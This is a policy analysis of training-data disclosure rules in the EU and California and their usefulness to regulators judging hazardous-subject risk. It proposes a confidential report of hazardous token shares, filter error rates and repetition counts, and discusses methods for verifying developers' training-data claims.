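A regulator that can't test every model below a compute threshold needs a way to choose which to test. It could ask developers what is in their training data, since two models with the same training compute can perform very differently on one subject. The EU and California already require developers to disclose some of this, but those rules mostly serve copyright holders and people whose personal data ends up in training sets.

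### The EU's public summary

Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of the model's training content, even if the model is open-source or far below 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary, which covers all stages of training. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

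The provider reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It doesn't have to report the mix of sources on the form. It has to name a public dataset only if the dataset exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type in the training set. The provider of a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave a 300-billion-token dataset unnamed. The WMDP team's biology papers total about 150 million tokens, which is 1/2,000 of that size.

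The section on filtering requires providers to describe only how they removed content that is illegal under EU law, such as terrorist material. Virology papers are generally legal, so a provider that removed them doesn't have to mention it. The same section excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", and the form has no field for reporting that a provider repeated a specialist collection twenty times.

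The list of websites could reveal more, because a provider that crawls the web must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. For a crawl of a million domains, the list would have 100,000 names, probably including any large archive of scientific papers. (Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower.) But readers still wouldn't know how much text came from each site or how often the model was trained on it.

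The summary could be most informative when a company modifies someone else's model, because it then covers only the added data, which may all concern one subject. However, small modifications such as Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B fall well below the compute threshold for this duty.

### Three published summaries

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 are typical of the largest developers' disclosures. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes Apertus 1.5, a family of models with openly available training data.

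| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Large public text datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | Six, with links |
| Websites crawled | Kinds of site only | Kinds of site only | No details |
| Filtering for harmful content | "Safety" and illegal content | Illegal content | Toxic text |
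| Share of text on hazardous subjects | Not given | Not given | Not given |

OpenAI's summary of Astra's training data lists academic, patent and technical sites. OpenAI also used other models to write extra text for subjects where specialised data is scarce, but the summary doesn't name those subjects or explain what OpenAI's safety filter removes. The summary is dated 2 September 2026, a day after OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, but the only related data it mentions are source code and technical documentation, neither of which is specific to security.

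Anthropic describes its filtering in a single sentence about removing illegal content. Readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic filtered Opus 5's data for weapons-related text, as its researchers did in experiments a year earlier.

The Apertus summary doesn't give the share of hazardous training data either, but it links to the datasets, so an outsider could estimate the share by running a classifier over them. The project's own filter wouldn't provide that estimate, because it targets toxic text and would probably pass a virology paper written in inoffensive language.

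The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found no summaries from six prominent developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The lab has since found 80 summaries, but its *GPAI Training Transparency* also lists 46 models that seem to need one and don't have it. The lab gives the Apertus 1.5 summary an A+ for usefulness, and the Astra and Opus 5 summaries a D+. These grades mainly reflect whether people could use a summary to enforce their rights, so even an A+ doesn't mean a reader could judge the risk from training data on a narrow subject.

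Some of the vagueness comes from companies leaving out information the form requests. When enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled.

### What the AI Office can ask for

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, can see more than the public can. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request technical documentation, run its own evaluations and demand changes, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Annex XI of the AI Act requires the documentation to include the type and origin of the training data and the methods used to clean and filter it. A thorough provider might therefore describe a filter for hazardous biology, but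 the annex doesn't require a breakdown of the data by hazardous subject.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set, about safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models, among others. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published training summaries.

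The Commission can also demand any additional information it needs to check compliance with the Act. For models above 10^25 FLOP, it could probably justify asking about hazardous text in their training data, because their providers must assess systemic risks. It lacks that justification for smaller models, whose providers have no such duty, even though compute is a less reliable indicator of danger for those models.

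### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, also requires a public summary. It applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022 and lists 12 categories of information, according to Goodwin (2026). The categories include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, but none concerns hazardous subjects.

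xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn the law in December 2025. It argued that the law was too vague, took valuable data without compensation and would "eviscerate" trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). In early March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. The judge found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, so the law's constitutionality is still undecided. The litigation still to come includes an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the privacy association IAPP.

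If a high-level summary can lead to a constitutional challenge, a public breakdown by subject would probably face a stronger one. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid part of the problem because competitors wouldn't see it.

### Proposals aimed at safety

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that governments should regulate data and models together, and that it is outdated to think the largest models drive the risk. The second claim goes too far, since large general models still beat small specialised ones on most broad tests. The paper also announces work on measuring what a dataset could add to a model's abilities. Such a measure would be very useful to a regulator, because a token count is only a rough substitute for it.

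Other proposals would restrict data before developers obtain it. In 2026, researchers proposed biosecurity data levels, which would sort biological data into tiers, similar to biosafety levels for laboratories. Most data would stay open, with stricter access limits on the small part most likely to give a model dangerous abilities.

This approach suits new laboratory measurements, because the institution that produces them can label them and control who gets a copy. It would do little about papers that are already on many websites. A regulator would still need to know what a developer did with restricted data after getting access.

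### What a confidential report should contain

A report designed for safety could be short. For each hazardous category, such as biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, the developer would tell the regulator:

- the token share after filtering, and how it counted those tokens
- how many different tokens there were, and how many times the model passed over them
- whether it increased the share late in training, and by how much
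- which filter it used, how much relevant text the filter catches, how often it gives false alarms, and what kinds of documents the developer tested it on
- how much synthetic text it added, and what source material that text was based on

The report should cover post-training as well, since a small amount of specialist fine-tuning can matter.

The error rates are needed to interpret the token share. Suppose a classifier flags a fraction f of all tokens, catches a fraction c of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags a fraction a of the rest. The estimated true share is

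s = (f − a) / (c − a)

If f is 1.2%, c is 90% and a is 1%, the share is about 0.22%. If a is really 1.1%, the share is about 0.11%. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate therefore changes the estimate by a factor of two, so a regulator shouldn't read much into small differences between companies.

### Two models with equal compute

Suppose two companies each train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. One filters its web text but also licenses an archive of specialist papers that isn't on the web.

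| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Filter for biology proxy text on the web | None | Catches 90% |
| Biology proxy text from the web | 45 billion tokens | 4.5 billion tokens |
| Specialist archive | None | 150 million tokens, seen 20 times near the end |
| Total share of biology proxy text | 0.30% | 0.05% |
| Exposures to a detail in one archive paper | 0 | 20 |

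Compute can't distinguish the two models, and average loss might even rank them in the wrong order. If filtering raised Model B's loss on biology web text by 0.5 nats, its average loss would be 0.0015 nats higher, assuming the test text had the same mix as Model A's training data. Text like the archive might make up 0.001% of a general test sample, so a 0.5-nat improvement on that text would lower the average by only 0.000005 nats.

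A report that gave only token shares would also mislead. Model A ranks higher by that measure, with six times as much biology proxy text, but the number of passes changes the ranking. Twenty exposures were enough for Lu and Zhang's small models to recall some rare facts, so Model B could know many details that Model A has never seen. Model B also saw those details late in training, so it had less time to forget them.

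The regulator would have good reason to test Model B first on rare specialist facts. Model A can probably answer more standard biology questions, so it might still rank first on a broader test. The report helps the regulator choose the right test for each model, but it can't replace the test results.

The details about the filter matter too. If company B measured the 90% catch rate on scientific papers and the filter catches only 60% of relevant web pages, 18 billion tokens remain instead of 4.5 billion, and the total share rises from 0.05% to 0.14%.

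### Checking the report

Company B might leave the archive out of its report. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) studies ways to catch this. It defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a model's weights.

In one of their methods, the developer commits to a random seed before training, which makes it harder to invent a convincing record afterwards. Another relies on models briefly overfitting to text they have just seen. If the loss on a document is unusually low at a checkpoint saved soon after the model supposedly trained on it, the document was probably in the data. The procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those known from earlier work on a related problem.

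It is harder to show that a developer used no other data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, suggests a method called proof of learning. The developer provides a series of checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. The verifier then repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and rejects the record if the result differs too much from the developer's checkpoint. Repeating every segment would require repeating the whole training run.

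A verifier could instead repeat a random sample of the training run, but might easily miss a small addition. Suppose the record divides a 15-trillion-token run into 10,000 equal segments, and the developer hid 3 billion tokens of specialist text in two of them. Repeating 100 segments would cost about $44,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices and have only a 2% chance of including either altered segment. The verifier might do better by measuring loss on a private set of specialist papers at every checkpoint, then repeating the segments where that loss fell sharply.

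If the developer spread the hidden text thinly over the whole run, every segment would be only slightly off, and repeated training can differ slightly even when nothing is hidden. Companies are also reluctant to hand over checkpoints. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) called research on such proofs nascent and described developers' statements about their data as general and unverifiable. That description still fits most summaries from the largest companies.

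An inspector could more easily check a reported share by sampling documents at random from the data. If 0.03% of documents are on the subject, a sample of about 330,000 should contain about 100 of them, enough to estimate the share to within about 10% of its true value, ignoring classification errors. Sampling would catch honest miscounts but not data that the developer withholds from the inspector.

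### Secrecy, categories and outside knowledge

Trade secrecy is a better argument against publishing the report than against requiring developers to give one to a regulator. The share of tokens about pathogens reveals little about how to build a good general model. The methods for repeating text late in training and generating synthetic data are more valuable secrets, but a regulator needs to know only how much text was repeated or generated, and on what subjects.

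A public table would also help attackers by showing them which models were trained on the most specialist text and which filters missed the most. This would matter particularly for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Even a confidential report could be stolen from the regulator, so it should contain only totals, without document titles or search terms.

Companies will disagree about what belongs in a hazardous category, just as researchers do. A regulator could reduce the problem by giving every developer the same classifier and the same labelled test documents. The resulting shares of hazardous text might all be wrong, but they would be easier to compare. The comparison would still be somewhat unfair, since a classifier trained on English would undercount hazardous text in a multilingual dataset.

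An inventory of training data can't cover what a model looks up or works out. The EU's form leaves out material that a model only retrieves while in use. Even a model trained on filtered data can use information supplied in the prompt, and models can sometimes infer facts that no document states. A high share of hazardous material in the training data is therefore a good reason to test a model, but a low share shouldn't exempt it from testing. The report would help least with cyberattacks, because a model can learn much of what it needs for them from ordinary code.
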